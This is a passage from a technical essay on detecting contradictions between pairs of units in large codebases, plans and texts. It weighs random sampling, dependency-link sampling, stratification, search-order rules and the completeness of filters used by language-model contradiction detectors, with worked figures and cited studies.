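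These results come mainly from one model, Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. A frontier model may keep its recall over much longer texts. But the small model had trained on about 20,000 examples of most of the tasks, while a reviewer facing a new codebase has had no such practice. The planted contradictions are also probably easier to find than real ones, because Singhal and colleagues warn that traces of machine writing in one half of each pair may give it away. They also compared four linear tasks with versions that require searching all pairs, and found that the gap between the two widened faster with length when the individual comparisons were harder. Recall for subtle flaws therefore probably falls faster than these averages suggest.

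### Letting a program arrange the reading

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a much stronger model, GPT-5, on a task called OOLONG-Pairs. The model receives a long list of short entries and has to name every pair that meets some condition, such as one about the entries' categories. On inputs of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100, again on F1, even though its context window, the most text it can take in at once, is 272,000 tokens.

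Zhang and colleagues then stored the text in a programming environment instead of giving it directly to the model. The model writes code that splits the text, sends each piece to a helper (a fresh copy of itself or a smaller model), and combines the answers. This arrangement is called a *recursive language model*. GPT-5's score rose to 58.0 with helpers, and to 76.0 when the helpers could call their own. With code but no helpers, it scored 43.9. When helpers could not call others, a query cost 33 cents on average, about twice as much as asking GPT-5 directly.

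GPT-5 is probably better at comparing things than its score of 0.1 suggests. The answer to an OOLONG-Pairs query is a long list, and a model that spots plenty of matching pairs can still fail to write them all out. A reviewer looking for one contradiction needs only one pair. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, report that a far smaller model, Qwen3-30B, scored 24 on the same task at the same length by reading directly. If the two papers score answers in the same way, much of the difference must come from the set-up.

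The 2026 paper also suggests that the recursive arrangement doesn't help automatically. Qwen3-30B scored 18 with it, slightly worse than without it. After training on short versions of six tasks, including OOLONG-Pairs with texts a quarter as long, it scored 75 with the recursive arrangement. The same training raised the score for direct reading only to 28. So the model had to learn how to divide up the work, and it could apply what it learned on short texts to longer ones.

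Splitting a text among helpers is a natural response to failing recall, and it works well for linear tasks. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) used the original OOLONG test, which asks for totals over the whole list, such as the most common category. GPT-5 scored 81.4% when it could divide the entries among helpers with their own tools, and 71.8% as a single coding agent. A helper can categorise an entry without seeing the others, but it can't find a relational flaw without seeing both units. If ten helpers read 100 units each, no helper sees both units in 90% of the pairs, so they will miss flaws in those pairs however carefully they read. To cover every pair, the program would have to follow something like the plan with 20 blocks and send out 190 overlapping batches.

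OOLONG-Pairs allows a shortcut around this. The helpers label each entry once, and ordinary code then works out which entries form pairs. The number of language-model judgements grows only linearly, and code can quickly do the comparisons, whose number grows quadratically. Some relational flaws allow the same shortcut. In the hospital plan, a helper could note for each step which floor it involves, on which days, and whether it needs the power or cuts it. A few lines of code would then find the freezers that lose power on Saturday. But somebody has to decide in advance to record the power supply, and the method misses contradictions about anything the helpers didn't record.

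Contradictions between free-form claims are harder to reduce to a table. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also tried five of the CTC-Bench tasks, including the contradiction search at a million tokens. A text of that length would contain roughly 24,000 claims, or nearly 300 million pairs, at the density of the shorter versions. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026, averaged 7.9 out of 100 on the five tasks when it read the text directly and 19.1 when it used the recursive arrangement. After training on worked examples built for this suite and seven other benchmarks, it averaged 39.8. The examples for CTC-Bench came from the benchmark's own generators, with the test items removed, so the model was trained on problems very similar to the test. The same model would probably do worse when reviewing an unfamiliar codebase.

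## How much power does sampling along dependency links restore?

Joint reading gives the reviewer more comparisons for the same amount of reading. The reviewer can also choose better pairs by sampling from those in which one part depends on the other, instead of from all pairs. Most pairs in a large work have little to do with each other, such as a file that formats dates and a file that draws buttons, and they make up nearly all of a random sample. Many works come with a record of their dependency links. A codebase shows which files import which others, and a plan lists the steps that must come before each step. A novelist may keep notes on who appears in each scene.

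### Linked and unlinked pairs

The running case has 3,000 links, so 3,000 of its 499,500 pairs are linked and 496,500 are not. Suppose exactly one pair is flawed, and it lies on a link with probability q, the link share. The reviewer checks b₁ of the m linked pairs and b₂ of the N − m unlinked ones, choosing at random within each group. If the flaw lies on a link, the chance of drawing it is b₁/m, and if it doesn't, the chance is b₂/(N − m). Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

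P(finding the flaw) = σ · [ q · b₁/m + (1 − q) · b₂/(N − m) ].

Recall multiplies the whole expression, so the figures below assume a perfect reader unless they state otherwise.

Let q be 0.6, an illustrative assumption; the next section gives measured values. If the reviewer uses all 500 checks on linked pairs, the chance of finding the flaw is 0.6 × 500/3,000, or 10%, compared with 0.1% for 500 random pairs. Each check of a linked pair has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the flaw, versus 1 in 1.24 million for an unlinked pair.

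Sampling along links is just as useful when there are several flaws. With ten flawed pairs, six of them on links, 500 link checks find at least one 66.5% of the time, compared with 1% for 500 random checks.

### How good the links have to be

Link sampling beats random sampling when qb/m is greater than b/N, which simplifies to

q > m/N.

In the running case m/N is 0.6%, so sampling along links beats random sampling if the links contain more than 0.6% of the flaws. Even if they contained only 5%, 500 checks of linked pairs would find a lone flaw 0.83% of the time, about eight times as often as random checks. In general, the gain is a factor of qN/m, where q is the share of flaws that fall on links. When q is 0.6, the gain is 99.9.

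Sampling along links helps if linked pairs are flawed more often than other pairs. Not every plausible filter selects pairs that are flawed more often. The similarity filter in Brackin's search of privacy policies may not have, since the panel confirmed flaws in the excluded pairs at a rate comparable to that in the included pairs.

Database engineers face the same trade-off when they look for duplicate records by *blocking*, which means comparing only records that share some feature, such as a postcode. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (2019) defines two measures of how well this works. *Pair completeness* is the share of true duplicates that remain among the pairs to be compared, which corresponds to q. The *reduction ratio* is the share of comparisons avoided, or 1 − m/N. For the running case these are 60% and 99.4%. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity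 Matching* (2024) warns that a small change in the reduction ratio can greatly increase the number of candidate pairs. A drop from 99.4% to 98.8% would double the number of linked pairs and, with q unchanged, halve the gain.

A reviewer who has no idea what q is might prefer to divide the checks in proportion to the size of each group. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) proved that, for metamorphic testing, proportional sampling never does worse than random sampling at detecting faults, however the tester divides up the possibilities. In metamorphic testing, testers compare several outputs of a program because nobody knows the right answer for any one of them. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for 10° and 370°.

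The guarantee holds, but it adds very little power here. Proportional sampling would put three of the 500 checks on links and 497 elsewhere, and its chance of finding a lone flaw is exactly b/N, as with random sampling. With 100 flawed pairs, 60 of them on links, it finds at least one 9.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for random sampling. Putting all 500 checks on links would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. *STADS* (2018), a paper that treats software testing as a search for new species, describes similar experiments by Duran and Ntafos, in which testers who sampled at least one input from every group did only slightly better than testers who sampled at random. The large gains come from favouring one group, and the reviewer needs some reason to think flaws are more common there.

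### Power still falls as the artifact grows

If the number of links per unit stays about the same as the artifact grows, m grows in proportion to n. With three links for every unit, as in the running case, the power of link sampling is qb/(3n). This falls as 1/n, while the power of random sampling falls as 1/n². The table keeps q at 0.6.

| Units (n) | Links (m) | Power of 500 random checks | Power of 500 checks, links first | Link checks for 10% power | Random checks for 10% power |
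|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 10.1% | 61.7% | 50 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 500 | 49,950 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 5,000 | 4,999,500 |

(At 100 units there are only 300 links, so the reviewer checks them all and spends the other 200 checks on unlinked pairs.)

A fixed budget therefore still loses power as the artifact grows, but a budget proportional to the artifact's size keeps power steady. The same is true of an ordinary audit of single units. Link sampling finds a lone flawed pair one-fifth as often as such an audit finds a lone bad unit, because q divided by the number of links per unit is 0.6/3 = 0.2.

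Three links per unit is a realistic figure for code. In *Hierarchical Small-Worlds in Software Architecture*, Valverde and Solé extracted the links between classes (the building blocks of object-oriented programs) in 80 C++ and Java systems. The wxWindows toolkit had 3,144 links among 1,309 classes, and a system listed as OIV had 3,903 among 1,214. *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks* (2016) reports 4,583 links among 1,300 functions in the call graph, or map of which functions call which others, of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login. At a larger scale, *Inter-Package Dependency Networks in Open-Source Software* found 3.79 links per package in the Debian operating system and 7.27 in a collection of packages for FreeBSD.

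The number of links per unit may not stay constant. Valverde and Solé describe the growth of links as almost linear, but the exponent they fitted was 1.17. With that exponent, ten times as many classes would have about 15 times as many links, and 500 checks at 10,000 units would have a power of 0.7% instead of 1%. They compared separate systems of different sizes, so the exponent doesn't directly measure how links increase as one system grows.

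Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos (2008), in *Graph Evolution*, followed individual networks over time and found that links usually grew as nᵃ, with a between 1 and 2, so the average unit gained links as the network expanded. Power then falls as 1/nᵃ. For citations among papers in theoretical high-energy physics, a was 1.68, so a tenfold increase in papers brings about 48 times as many links. Sampling these citations to find contradictions between papers and the work they cite would keep only about a third of the improvement from 1/n² to 1/n, measured by the exponent. None of the networks described in the paper is a codebase, a novel or a plan.

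### Checking every link

With 3,000 checks, the reviewer can cover every link. At a minute each, that takes 50 hours and gives a 60% chance of finding the flaw. More link checks can't raise that chance, because there is a 40% chance that the flaw isn't on a link. The power of link sampling therefore can't exceed the link share q, and with recall σ below 1, a single pass reaches only σq.

To get past the 60% ceiling, the reviewer has to start checking unlinked pairs. Reaching 95% requires checking seven eighths of them, which brings the total to about 437,400 checks, compared with 474,525 for random sampling. Following links therefore reduces the number of checks needed to reach 60% by a factor of about a hundred, but saves less than a tenth of the checks needed to reach 95%.

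Epidemiologists use the same formula to decide where to look for a new disease. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, imagine a country that keeps ten test herds to catch the first arrival of bluetongue virus in its cattle. The country has 20 farms in a narrow border zone and 1,000 elsewhere. With five test herds in each area, the chance of catching the first infection is 22%, compared with 0.93% if all ten are placed at random.

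Their calculation treats the border zone as ten times as risky as the rest of the country put together, which gives the zone ten chances in eleven of being where the virus arrives. If each border farm were ten times as risky as each farm elsewhere, the zone would have only one chance in six, and the 22% would drop to about 4%. Reviewers can make the same mistake with links by confusing the risk of each linked pair with the total risk of all linked pairs. In the running case, if each linked pair were ten times as likely to be flawed as each unlinked pair, q would be only about 6%.

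By Cameron and colleagues' figures, moving all ten herds to the border would raise the chance of detection to 43%. The five herds in the interior add only 0.04 percentage points, but without them the country would have no chance of catching an infection that started in the interior. Cameron and colleagues therefore warn against leaving out low-risk areas.

### Pairs two steps apart

Some unlinked pairs are more likely than others to contain a flaw. For example, two files that never refer to each other may both import the same settings file and make different assumptions about it. These files are two steps apart in the link graph, where units are points and dependency links are lines. The reviewer can group all the pairs by this distance and sample the groups at different rates. Statisticians call the groups strata and the method *stratified sampling*.

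The running case has 1,000 units and 3,000 links. Each link joins two units, so the average unit has six neighbours. Six neighbours form 15 pairs, and the units in each pair are two steps apart unless they are also linked directly. If every unit had six neighbours and few of these pairs coincided, there would be about 15,000 two-step pairs and about 481,500 pairs further apart. We assume that the flaw is on a direct link with probability 0.60, in a two-step pair with probability 0.25 and in a more distant pair with probability 0.15.

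The chance that one check finds the flaw is 0.60/3,000, or one in 5,000, for a direct link, one in 60,000 for a two-step pair, and one in 3.2 million for any other pair. Moving a check from a two-step pair to an unchecked direct link therefore raises the chance of finding the flaw. To make the best use of the budget, the reviewer should check every direct link first, then every two-step pair, and only then the others.

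| Budget | Direct links checked | Two-step pairs checked | Other pairs checked | Power | Power of random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 71.7% | 2.0% |
| 18,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 85% | 3.6% |
| 339,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 321,000 | 95% | 67.9% |

A small budget is best spent entirely on direct links, which may seem reckless to anyone used to spreading a sample around. But spreading it would only lower the chance of finding a lone flaw. The reviewer doesn't need accurate flaw shares to get the order right, either. Direct links should come first as long as they hold more than a fifth as many flaws as the two-step pairs, because there are five times as many two-step pairs. (An opponent who knows the order can of course put the flaw at the end of it.)

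This is a standard result in search theory. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a searcher who opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden target. If the searcher always recognises the target, the fastest strategy on average is to open the boxes in decreasing order of probability divided by search time, a rule Richard Bellman published in 1957. Here, each pair of units is a box. If unrelated units take longer to compare, because the reader has to learn about two subsystems instead of one, that is another reason to leave them until last.

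Under this rule, the search takes about 42,000 checks on average, compared with 250,000 in random order. The 42,000 figure is misleading because it comes mostly from the 15% of cases in which the flaw is in a distant pair. Half the time, the reviewer finds the flaw within 2,500 checks.

Imperfect recall changes the order. Lidbetter gives David Blackwell's rule for searchers who can overlook the target, which is to always open the box with the highest chance per unit of time of revealing the target on the next look, given everything searched so far. If the reviewer notices four flaws in five, a second look at a direct link finds the flaw about one time in 31,000, since the first look would have missed it only a fifth of the time. A first look at a two-step pair finds it one time in 75,000, so the reviewer should go through all the direct links twice before starting on the two-step pairs. This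 holds whenever recall is below about 92%, but it assumes that the second look is independent of the first. If the reviewer missed the flaw because they didn't understand the code, they should move on sooner or give the links to somebody else.

### Reading linked units together

Reviewers can combine links with joint reading by putting linked units in the same batch. Ten random batches of 100 units contain about a tenth of the links. If the reviewer instead groups the units by subsystem, and half of the links fall inside a batch, a single reading of the whole work with perfect recall finds the flaw about 34% of the time. The links account for 30 percentage points of this (half of 60%). For the same amount of reading, the detection rate would be 9.9% with random batches and 10% with 500 links checked separately.

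How many links a batch can capture depends on how the work is built. Valverde and Solé found that software is strongly clustered, meaning that two classes linked to the same third class are often linked to each other. Their clustering measure was 0.235 for wxWindows, compared with 0.004 for a random network of the same size. Sensible batches therefore probably exist, but Valverde and Solé didn't test batches of any particular size.

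### Estimating how many flaws there are

Sometimes the reviewer wants to know how many pairs are flawed instead of whether any are. The best division of the budget is then quite different. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, give the classical rule, which Tchuprov published in 1923 and Neyman in 1934. In the terms used here, a group h that contains N_h pairs should receive

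b_h = b · N_h S_h / (sum of N S over all groups),

where S_h is the standard deviation within the group. This minimises the variance of the estimated total. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a pair is flawed, S_h is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of flawed pairs in the group.

If 100 flawed pairs are divided as before, with 60 on direct links, 25 in two-step pairs and 15 further away, Neyman's rule puts 57 of the 500 checks on direct links, 82 on two-step pairs and 361 on the rest. Most checks go to the last group, where each is least likely to find a flaw, because the group is so large that a small error in its rate would make the estimated total inaccurate. With this division, the chance of finding a lone flaw would be 1.3%, compared with 10% when every check goes to a direct link.

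The reviewer must also weight the results. A sample that favours links contains too many flaws, so the raw rate is too high. The correction is to divide each flaw found by the probability that the sample would include its pair:

estimated flawed pairs = sum over groups of (N_h / b_h) × (flaws found in group h).

Under Neyman's division, a linked pair has a 57 in 3,000 chance of selection, so a flaw found there counts as about 53 flawed pairs. A flaw among the most distant pairs counts as 1,334. Suppose the reviewer finds one flaw and it is on a direct link. The raw rate of one in 500 would suggest 999 flawed pairs in the artifact, but the weighted estimate is 53. Over many repetitions the weighted estimates average 100, the true number. (This assumes perfect recall. A reader who misses a fifth of the flaws will produce estimates that are a fifth too low.)

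The weights are defined only if every pair had some chance of selection. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* explains that a survey of herds can favour high-risk groups and still count as probability sampling, because the investigator can calculate each herd's chance of selection. A reviewer who checks only links can estimate how many links are flawed, but has no basis for estimating how many pairs are flawed in the whole work.

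At a budget of 500 checks, this estimate is almost useless even with the best division, because its standard error is 166 flawed pairs when the true number is 100. Simple random sampling is worse, with a standard error of 316. At a budget of about 26,600 checks or more, Neyman's rule would assign the direct links more than 3,000 checks, which exceeds the number of direct links. Survey statisticians then check every direct link, spread the surplus checks over the other groups and repeat the calculation. Wesołowski and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the best possible division.

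### When the gain disappears

Sampling along links helps little when most pairs are linked. Suppose a novel's heroine appears in 900 of its 1,000 scenes and the reviewer links any two scenes that share a character. She alone creates 404,550 links, or 81% of all pairs. Even if 95% of the contradictions were between linked scenes, a randomly chosen linked pair would be only 1.17 times as likely to contain a contradiction as a pair chosen at random from the whole novel. Rarer features make better links because they connect fewer pairs, and a minor character who appears in ten scenes creates only 45 links.

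Published code networks are far less dense than that. *Software systems through complex networks science* (2012) lists 10,049 links among the 1,516 classes in the core of the Java language, about twice as many per class as in the running case, but these links make up only 0.9% of all pairs. With q at 0.6, checking 500 of the links would find a lone flaw among them 3% of the time.

Code does have units that are linked to almost everything. Valverde and Solé found that most classes have one or two links and a very few have a great many. If ten general utility files are linked to every other file in the artifact, they add 9,945 links to the original 3,000. If the flaws stay where they were, the power of 500 checks falls from 10% to 2.3%. The reviewer can avoid this loss by putting the links to such files in a separate group and checking them later, unless there is reason to think those links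 are unusually prone to flaws. Such files also make grouping by distance less useful. If even one unit is linked to all the others, every pair is at most two steps apart, so the two-step group no longer narrows the search.

Missing links can lower the ceiling on power without weakening a small sample. Suppose the record omits a fifth of the links, along with a fifth of the flaws that lie on links. The 500 checks then come from 2,400 links that hold 48% of the flaws, so their power is still 10%, but the ceiling falls from 60% to 48%. False links dilute a small sample but leave the ceiling unchanged. A reviewer with a small budget should therefore prefer a short, accurate list of links, while one who plans to check every link should prefer a long one.

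However, the fifth of links that tools miss is unlikely to be random. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) examines three tools that work out a Java program's call graph without running it, and 1,459 calls that occurred at run time but were absent from the tools' graphs. In one example, a program loads a class whose name is stored in a variable. One of the tools can't resolve the name, so it omits the call and gives no warning. Programmers are probably also more likely to make mistakes about connections that only appear at run time. If the missing fifth held half of the linked flaws, the power of 500 checks would fall to 6.25% and the ceiling to 30%.

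Such gaps are common. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which 62 of 92 Android apps had calls missing from their graphs. In *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022), one analysis missed 15,060 calls that occurred at run time, and the paper notes that finding more real calls can mean admitting more false ones. As a partial remedy, Rafieian and colleagues added warnings to the tools at the points where calls get lost. The warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the missed calls in programs not used to develop them. A reviewer could treat the flagged places as another group of pairs to check.

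Finally, the links themselves may be expensive to obtain. *STADS* works out how long the most effective systematic testing method can take per test before random testing becomes more efficient, and a similar limit applies here. Suppose the reviewer has B minutes, needs T of them to recover the links, and spends one minute on each check. Link sampling still beats random sampling if

T < B · (1 − m/(qN)).

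In the running example, the reviewer could spend almost 495 of the 500 minutes recovering links, then check five linked pairs and still do as well as by checking 500 random pairs. For code, a program can extract the imports in seconds, so the time needed to recover links is hardly an objection.

A novel without notes is harder, because somebody has to read every scene to list who is in it. At half a minute per scene, that takes all 500 minutes and leaves no time for checks. A perfect reader who instead spent those minutes reading the scenes in ten random batches would have a 9.9% chance of finding the flaw. The list helps only if the reviewer has more time. With 3,500 minutes, the reviewer could make the list and check all 3,000 links, for a 60% chance. Seven rounds of reading in random batches would take as long and give a perfect reader a 52% chance. A reader who notices half the flaws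 in a batch would have a 30% chance.

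## Do real flaws lie on the links one can see?

The link share q of 60% was an assumption, and the detection power of link sampling depends on it. If q is 9%, 500 checks of linked pairs find a lone flaw 1.5% of the time instead of 10%, and a reviewer who checks all 3,000 links still has a 91% chance of missing it. To measure q properly, researchers would have to collect relational flaws found without following links, then count how many lie on links. Published work mostly offers substitutes, such as records of which files programmers change together and the results of automated searches for contradictions.

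### Files that change together

A version history shows which files programmers changed in each commit, a set of changes saved together. Two files that often change in the same commit have a *logical dependency*, even if neither mentions the other. Imports and calls are *structural dependencies*, which a reviewer can see in the code.

Oliva and Gerosa (2011), in *On the interplay between structural and logical dependencies in open-source software*, mined 150,000 commits from the Apache Software Foundation. They concluded that 91% of logical dependencies join artifacts with no structural relation. If flaws followed the same pattern, q would be 9%.

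Geipel and Schweitzer (2012), in *The Link between Dependency and Cochange*, found a strong correlation between the two kinds of dependency in Java programs. This result and the seemingly opposite one can both be true because so few pairs are linked. In the running case, 0.6% of all pairs are linked, so if linked pairs made up 9% of the co-changing pairs, that would be 15 times their share of all pairs. That factor of 15 helps a reviewer with a small budget, but a reviewer who wants to be nearly sure of finding the flaw also has to account for the 91% of co-changing pairs that are not linked.

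Other studies suggest a higher share, though none measures quite the same thing. *Investigating and Recommending Co-Changed Entities for JavaScript Programs* (2021) looked at edits that touched several functions or other pieces of code. On average, 49% of these edits included pieces with a syntactic relation, such as one referring to another, with a range of 36% to 60% across projects. But an edit counts as soon as two of its pieces are related, and an edit that touches ten functions contains 45 pairs, so the share of related pairs could be far lower than 49%. On the other hand, the analysis can't detect every reference in JavaScript, which could make the 49% figure too low.

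*Enhancing Software Maintenance* (2024) describes CoRanker, a tool that ranks pairs of methods (the functions inside a class) by how likely they are to change together. Its developers examined the top-ranked pair in 20 of its lists and found direct dependencies in 15, but 12 of those 15 pairs were within a single class. A reviewer who treats each class as one unit would exclude those 12. Of the remaining eight pairs, three (37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 76%) were linked by a call and five had no explicit link. Those five mostly concerned memory management, multithreading and communication between packages, where programmers can easily make incompatible assumptions.

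So q depends partly on how the reviewer divides the work. Dividing it into smaller units turns some flaws within a unit into flaws between neighbouring units. Neighbouring units are usually linked, so q goes up even though the code hasn't changed.

### Why a shared change is not a flaw

Co-change is only a rough guide to where flaws lie. When two files change together, a programmer has usually remembered that they need to agree. The danger is that a programmer forgets, for example by switching a timeout from seconds to milliseconds in one file and overlooking another file that reads it. The version history will then show a change to the first file only, and if the two files have never changed together before, nothing in the history connects them.

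*GitCF* (2026), a paper on catching such incomplete changes, points out this weakness in two earlier tools, Rose and TARMAQ. Both use past co-changes to recommend other code to update, so neither can recommend code that has never changed along with the code being edited. A mismatch present since the first version of both files may also leave no trace in the change history.

The history also contains many co-changes that don't indicate a link between the files. If one commit updates the copyright year in all 1,000 files, all 499,500 pairs have changed together. Researchers usually count only pairs that change together often enough, but the percentages they report then depend partly on the threshold they choose.

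Using the history to shorten the list of links is therefore risky. Geipel and Schweitzer found that about half of all dependencies never took part in a co-change. In *Software Change Dynamics*, which covers 35 large Java projects, they also report that a few dependencies transmit most of the changes that spread between classes. A reviewer who drops the inactive half of the 3,000 links doubles the power of 500 checks from 10% to 20%, provided that all the linked flaws are in the active half. If half of those flaws are in the inactive links, dropping these links leaves the power at 10% and halves the maximum that further checks could reach.

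Studies of actual defects address the question more directly. *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* starts from the observation that faults reported by customers often come from dependencies the developers hadn't recognised. Its data cover eight years of development and 154 developers across two companies' projects. Every kind of dependency it examined made failures more likely, but logical dependencies explained most of the variation, which suggests that structural links miss something important. The evidence for logical dependencies is mixed, though. *GitCF* cites one study in which defective methods had significantly more co-change relationships than sound ones, and another in which the number of times a module had co-changed was not a useful predictor of defects compared with simpler measures, such as the number of revisions.

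These studies identify units that are prone to defects, whereas q concerns pairs. A file with many dependencies may fail because it is complicated, and the fault may lie entirely inside it. Still, knowing one of the two units in a flawed pair would help a lot. Only 999 pairs contain any given unit, so 500 checks would find the flaw half the time. If we knew only that one of ten equally suspicious files was involved, 9,945 pairs would contain at least one of the ten, and the chance would fall to 5%.

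### Which links a reviewer can see

One of the Mars Climate Orbiter's two programs depended on the other for thruster data. But a list of imports might not have shown this, since programs can exchange data through files without either importing the other. So whether a flaw lies on a listed link depends on who draws up the list and how.

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the lists can differ. Mathlib is a library of mathematics written in the programming language Lean, whose compiler checks every proof and records each definition and theorem the proof relies on. The library has 308,129 such entries and 8.4 million dependencies among them, 74.2% of which don't appear in the source code because the compiler adds them. Even for a + 0 = a, the compiler inserts references to the definitions of addition and of numerals.

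A list of imports has the opposite problem. Importing a file in Lean brings in everything in it, and developers use a median of only 1.6% of what they import. Sampling along imports would therefore spend many checks on material that the importing file never touches, while a list drawn from the visible text would leave out most of the real dependencies. (Many of the hidden ones are probably too routine to matter to a reviewer.)

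Mathlib's developers sort its contents by name into subject groups, and 50.9% of the dependencies cross from one group to another. A reviewer who read each group as a batch would cover about half of the links, the same share as in the earlier example of reading by subsystem. But some groups are too large for anyone to read at once, and smaller batches would cover fewer links. These figures don't measure q, because the study maps dependencies, not errors.

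### Where contradictions lie in text

A story has no import statements to show which passages are linked, and comparing passages that are close together would probably help a reviewer very little. In the model-written stories that Li, Guo and colleagues studied, the passages that contradicted each other over geography were on average 31.0% of the story's length apart, only slightly closer than the 33.3% expected for two points chosen at random. Some of these pairs could be very close together, but others would then have to be far apart to produce that average, and the reviewer would miss them.

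Shared subject matter is a more natural link, since two passages can contradict each other only if they bear on the same thing. If the reviewer links all passages that mention the same object, q should be fairly high. But broad subjects, like the heroine who appears in 900 scenes, link almost everything, while narrow ones miss connections that need background knowledge. In the hospital plan, the electrician's step concerns power and the pharmacist's concerns freezers, so narrow subjects would not link them. Both steps mention the third floor, but a hundred others might mention it too.

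Brackin's search of privacy policies provides some evidence on whether a pair's topic helps predict a contradiction. In the 2026 policies, 59% of the pairs that reached the panel of language models had at least one side about selling data or sharing it with third parties. Among the pairs the panel initially confirmed as contradictions, the share was 70%. Favouring this topic would therefore have multiplied the chance that a check finds a contradiction by only 1.17. In a second collection of policies, from 2015, the factor was 1.05. Neither difference is statistically significant.

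Estimates of q can also be circular. In the Wikipedia study by Semnani and colleagues, all 23 confirmed contradictions were between passages that the search engine had linked, so counting them would give q = 100%.

Testing with planted flaws is circular in another way, because whoever plants them decides where they go. In the test by Ahuja and colleagues, every planted error contradicts the first act, so a reviewer who compared only first-act scenes with later ones would get q = 100%. Nobody knows what q would be for a novelist's own mistakes. Planted contradictions also tend to share wording with the passages they contradict, because a model writes them from those passages.

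Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, required this similarity. They had a model falsify passages with as few changes as possible, keeping most of the words the same. In one example, the model changed the location of the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva and left the rest of the sentence alone, so the two versions share 16 of their 18 distinct words. Real contradictions can occur between passages that are less alike. Brackin's panel unanimously confirmed one between Microsoft's promise to use personal data in the least identifiable form necessary and its practice of storing some data with unique identifiers. That pair scored 0.51 for similarity, just above the cut-off of 0.5.

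### What filters leave out

Most automated searches for contradictions discard nearly all pairs before checking any, and many report the share discarded, called the reduction ratio. A high reduction ratio is not evidence of high pair completeness, the measure that corresponds to q. A program that discards 96% of pairs at random has a reduction ratio of 96%, but it also loses 96% of the flaws.

MIRAGE protects question-answering systems from false documents. It retrieves 20 passages for each question, splits them into sentences and looks for contradictions between sentences from different sources. To save time, it compares two sentences only if they share at least 62% of the distinct words in the shorter one. In a test on 30 samples, this reduced the average number of pairs per question by 96.1% (from 971 to 38) when half of the passages were false, and by 97.4% (from 1,215 to 31) when all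 of them were.

Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss contradictions when the wording differs a lot or when a passage misleads by omission, but they don't count the misses. In the hospital plan, for example, "The electrician cuts the power to the third floor on Saturday" has nine distinct words and shares only four of them, or 44%, with "The pharmacy installs its vaccine freezers on the third floor on Friday", so MIRAGE would never compare the two. MIRAGE can tolerate some misses because it tends to ignore the passages and let the model answer from memory if it finds too little agreement among them, but a reviewer who has to vouch for a plan has no such fallback.

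*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) uses a different filter for legal documents. It pairs each sentence with at most the five most similar ones, based on a language model's numerical summaries of their meaning. Applied to 1,000 units, this rule would leave at most 5,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or about 1%, and the number of pairs would grow in proportion to n instead of n². The filter also drops sentences of fewer than ten words, so a short clause such as "Remote work is mandatory" would never reach the checker.

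Checking the remaining pairs carefully can't make up for this. Two human annotators agreed on about 95% of the LegalWiz pairs, which suggests that the labels are consistent, but they labelled only pairs that had passed the filter. When people read whole documents with planted contradictions, they detected the contradictions in only 43% of cases, so human reading is a poor way to find out what the filter missed.

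At the far end, *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) extracted 527,907 claims from biomedical abstracts. These form about 139 billion pairs, of which it kept 50,000, or roughly one in 2.8 million. It compared claims only within each of five fields and kept at most 10,000 pairs per field, choosing similar claims that showed signs of disagreement. This is a sensible way to build a balanced test, but the cap fixed the number of pairs in advance, regardless of how many contradictions the abstracts contained.

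### A filter whose losses somebody counted

Brackin's study is unusual because it shows what some of the filters threw away. Its first filters removed 95.9% of the pairs. In the later run, which covered both collections of policies, the panel judged every pair that the small model had flagged, on either side of the similarity cut-off. An earlier pilot on whole passages had tested the small model by having the panel judge pairs it hadn't flagged. We can use these results to calculate each filter's completeness and its gain over random choice (the share of contradictions kept divided by the share of pairs kept).

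| Filter | Pairs before | Pairs kept | Confirmed contradictions kept | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity cut-off, 2026 policies | 834 | 348 (42%) | 29 of 56 (52%) | 1.24 |
| Similarity cut-off, 2015 policies | 1,177 | 422 (36%) | 58 of 155 (37%) | 1.04 |
| Small model's flags, pilot | 1,138 | 71 (6%) | 14 of 126 (11%) | 1.78 |

For the 2015 policies, the similarity cut-off did little better than discarding the same number of pairs at random. In the pilot, the small model's flags had a reduction ratio of 94% but a completeness of only 11%.

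Another filter may have been worse than random. It discards a pair when the promise states an exception that seems to cover the practice, such as "except with service providers". Thirty pairs that it would have discarded reached the panel from an earlier pass. The panel confirmed eight of them (27%), compared with 9.5% of the pairs that passed the filter. Thirty is a small sample, and the panel may have been wrong about those eight. Or drafters may contradict themselves most often where they write exceptions.

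All these figures depend on the panel's verdicts, which have not been validated. In the pilot, a human reviewer judged 45 of the 71 flagged pairs to be genuine contradictions, while the panel dismissed 57 of the 71. If the reviewer was right, the small model's flags were correct considerably more often than the table suggests. The similarity results are also incomplete, because even the later run covered only pairs that had passed a looser version of the cut-off.

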